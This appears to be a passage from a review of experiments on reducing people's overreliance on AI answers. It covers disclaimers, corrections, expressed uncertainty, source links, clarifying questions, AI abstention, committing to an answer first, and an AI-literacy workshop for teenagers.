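*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings with corrections in two experiments with about 1,200 American adults. Participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, which argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated how much they agreed with claims such as that these tax cuts would help all of society.

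In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others read a passage before the article explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. Neither measure significantly reduced the article's influence. The passage did lower people's trust in AI in general, so a person can lose trust in AI and still believe what a particular AI has written.

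The second experiment added a 77-word correction after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarized the case against the theory. The correction lowered agreement with the article's position by 0.36 standard deviations, so about 64% of people who didn't read it agreed more than the average person who did. A longer passage discrediting AI, shown before the article, lowered agreement by 0.25 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. The effects of the two measures did not differ reliably.

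People who got both the passage and the correction agreed with the statements roughly as much as people who had never read the misleading article. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could have missed some remaining influence.

Everyone who got a disclaimer, a passage or a correction was given a misleading article, so the experiments don't show how much these measures would also make people doubt an accurate one. The passage would probably do this more than a correction aimed at one article, because it lowered trust in AI generally. But only someone who already knows that an answer is wrong can correct it. A newspaper can correct a false claim that many people have read, but nobody checks most of what a chatbot tells one person about their tax return.

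### Doubt and sources inside the answer

A chatbot could help by expressing doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. When the AI expressed uncertainty, people accepted fewer of its wrong answers and answered more medical questions correctly, particularly when it used the first person, as in the paper's title. Since accuracy rose, people must have gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones.

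Whether this holds for a chatbot in daily use depends on which answers it expresses doubt about. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 two-choice questions right, and that expressing doubt lowers acceptance of any answer by 30 percentage points. If it expresses doubt about 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 5 of its right ones, people reject 2.4 more wrong answers and 1.5 more right ones, so they end up with more correct answers overall. If it still doubts the same 8 wrong answers but also doubts 10 right ones, people reject 3 more right answers and end up worse off. If it expresses doubt about every answer, the doubt is just another general disclaimer and doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

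In a later study by several of the same researchers, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with access to prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, although explanations increased reliance on right answers more. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and better models may produce fewer contradictions.

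Links can help only if they lead to relevant sources and people use them. Kim and Vaughan's team cite an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on links. Both links and explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions. A link that nobody opens may mainly make the answer look better researched.

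### Questions that make people feel understood

Assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these questions affect people's scrutiny of the answer. The researchers gave 180 adults everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing an installation that would take two weeks.

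People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among those who had not. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% compared with 61%), spent less time reading the recommendations (an average of 55 seconds compared with 81), and were more satisfied with the assistant.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations matched the preferences people had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random. But matching those preferences doesn't excuse overlooking a broken requirement that was still on the screen. People were also worse at catching errors in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of the recommendations with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Being asked how they wanted the lock installed may have convinced them that the assistant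 had taken care of the installation.

Afterward, the researchers pointed out each planted error and asked whether people had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. One possible reason a general disclaimer does so little is that it creates only a vague suspicion, though these figures rely on people's own recollections.

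### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

Developers are working on AI systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, so that fewer wrong answers reach people. Declining could also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. Each person chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then switch. One group got advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the middle decisions.

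Both groups got advice in the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. "Experts" are the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups' responses differed significantly, but the drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. The self-rated experts seem to have found constant advice tiring to evaluate, and a few breaks from it made them more receptive.

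All of the advice was sound, so the experiment measured only whether people accepted right answers. The benefit of accepting them is uncertain, because each decision had two equally good options and the AI often recommended switching from one to the other.

If experts also became more willing to accept wrong advice, they would lose some of the protection. The AI would have to withhold at least 28% of its wrong answers (1 − 38.2/53.3) to offset experts' greater willingness to follow the rest, assuming they accept right and wrong advice at the same rates. The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, which would help people avoid errors only if its advice was wrong more often than their own judgment.

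### Deciding before looking

Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompting people to deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked those systems less. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way toward others' advice, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. If deciding first makes people move even less, they would accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

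Committing to an answer before seeing advice is not enough by itself to prevent deference. Wolczynski's participants all chose an option first, and the non-experts who always got advice still switched in nearly three quarters of the final decisions. Jones's students also answered first, and many gave up correct answers they had been very confident in.

Those experiments can't show how much deciding first helps, because every participant did it. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, with the same mix of right and wrong AI answers in both groups. The effect should be largest on questions people can work out for themselves, like Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because people who don't know a fact, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, have little to commit to.

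### A two-hour lesson for teenagers

Schools could instead teach students how to question an AI. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how chatbots generate text and why they make mistakes, and students practiced judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, 116 students in grades 8 and 9, typically aged 13 to 15, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Of these students, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

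For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half the questions were well written, and half left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a vague suggested question | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a good suggested question | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a vague question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

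The workshop students rejected more of the vague questions than students without the training did, while the difference for good questions was small enough to be due to chance. But the two effects did not differ reliably, so the workshop may have just made students less willing to accept any suggestion. The stronger evidence that it helped is that workshop students followed up twice as often after using a vague question and were better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Their scores also did not fall when they rejected a good question, whereas students without the training tended to replace it with a worse one and score lower.

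None of these figures measures how often students followed wrong answers, because the researchers planted weak questions rather than errors. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru that is more directly about wrong answers. According to its title, a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. The two results are compatible, because a student can learn to ask better questions without learning to spot wrong answers.

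### Children and older adults

Most of these measures have been tested on young or middle-aged adults. Vicente and Matute's participants averaged about 19 years old in the first experiment and in their early to mid-thirties in the other two, and Zheng's were between 19 and 48. Spearing's included people as old as 86, but the main analyses pooled all ages, so they don't show whether corrections work as well for older adults as for younger ones.

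For younger children, the closest evidence comes from experiments that had other purposes. In Flanagan's word game, children as young as four got feedback, and in the smart-speaker experiment, children as young as three got a warning from an adult. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the feedback or warning, so neither shows how much these measures helped.

A warning may also need a different form at different ages. Vicente and Matute's participants read the warning once, at the start of a task of about 15 minutes. Older adults who have more trouble keeping information in mind might benefit more from a reminder beside each answer. A preschooler who cannot read would need to hear the warning from the speaker or a parent.
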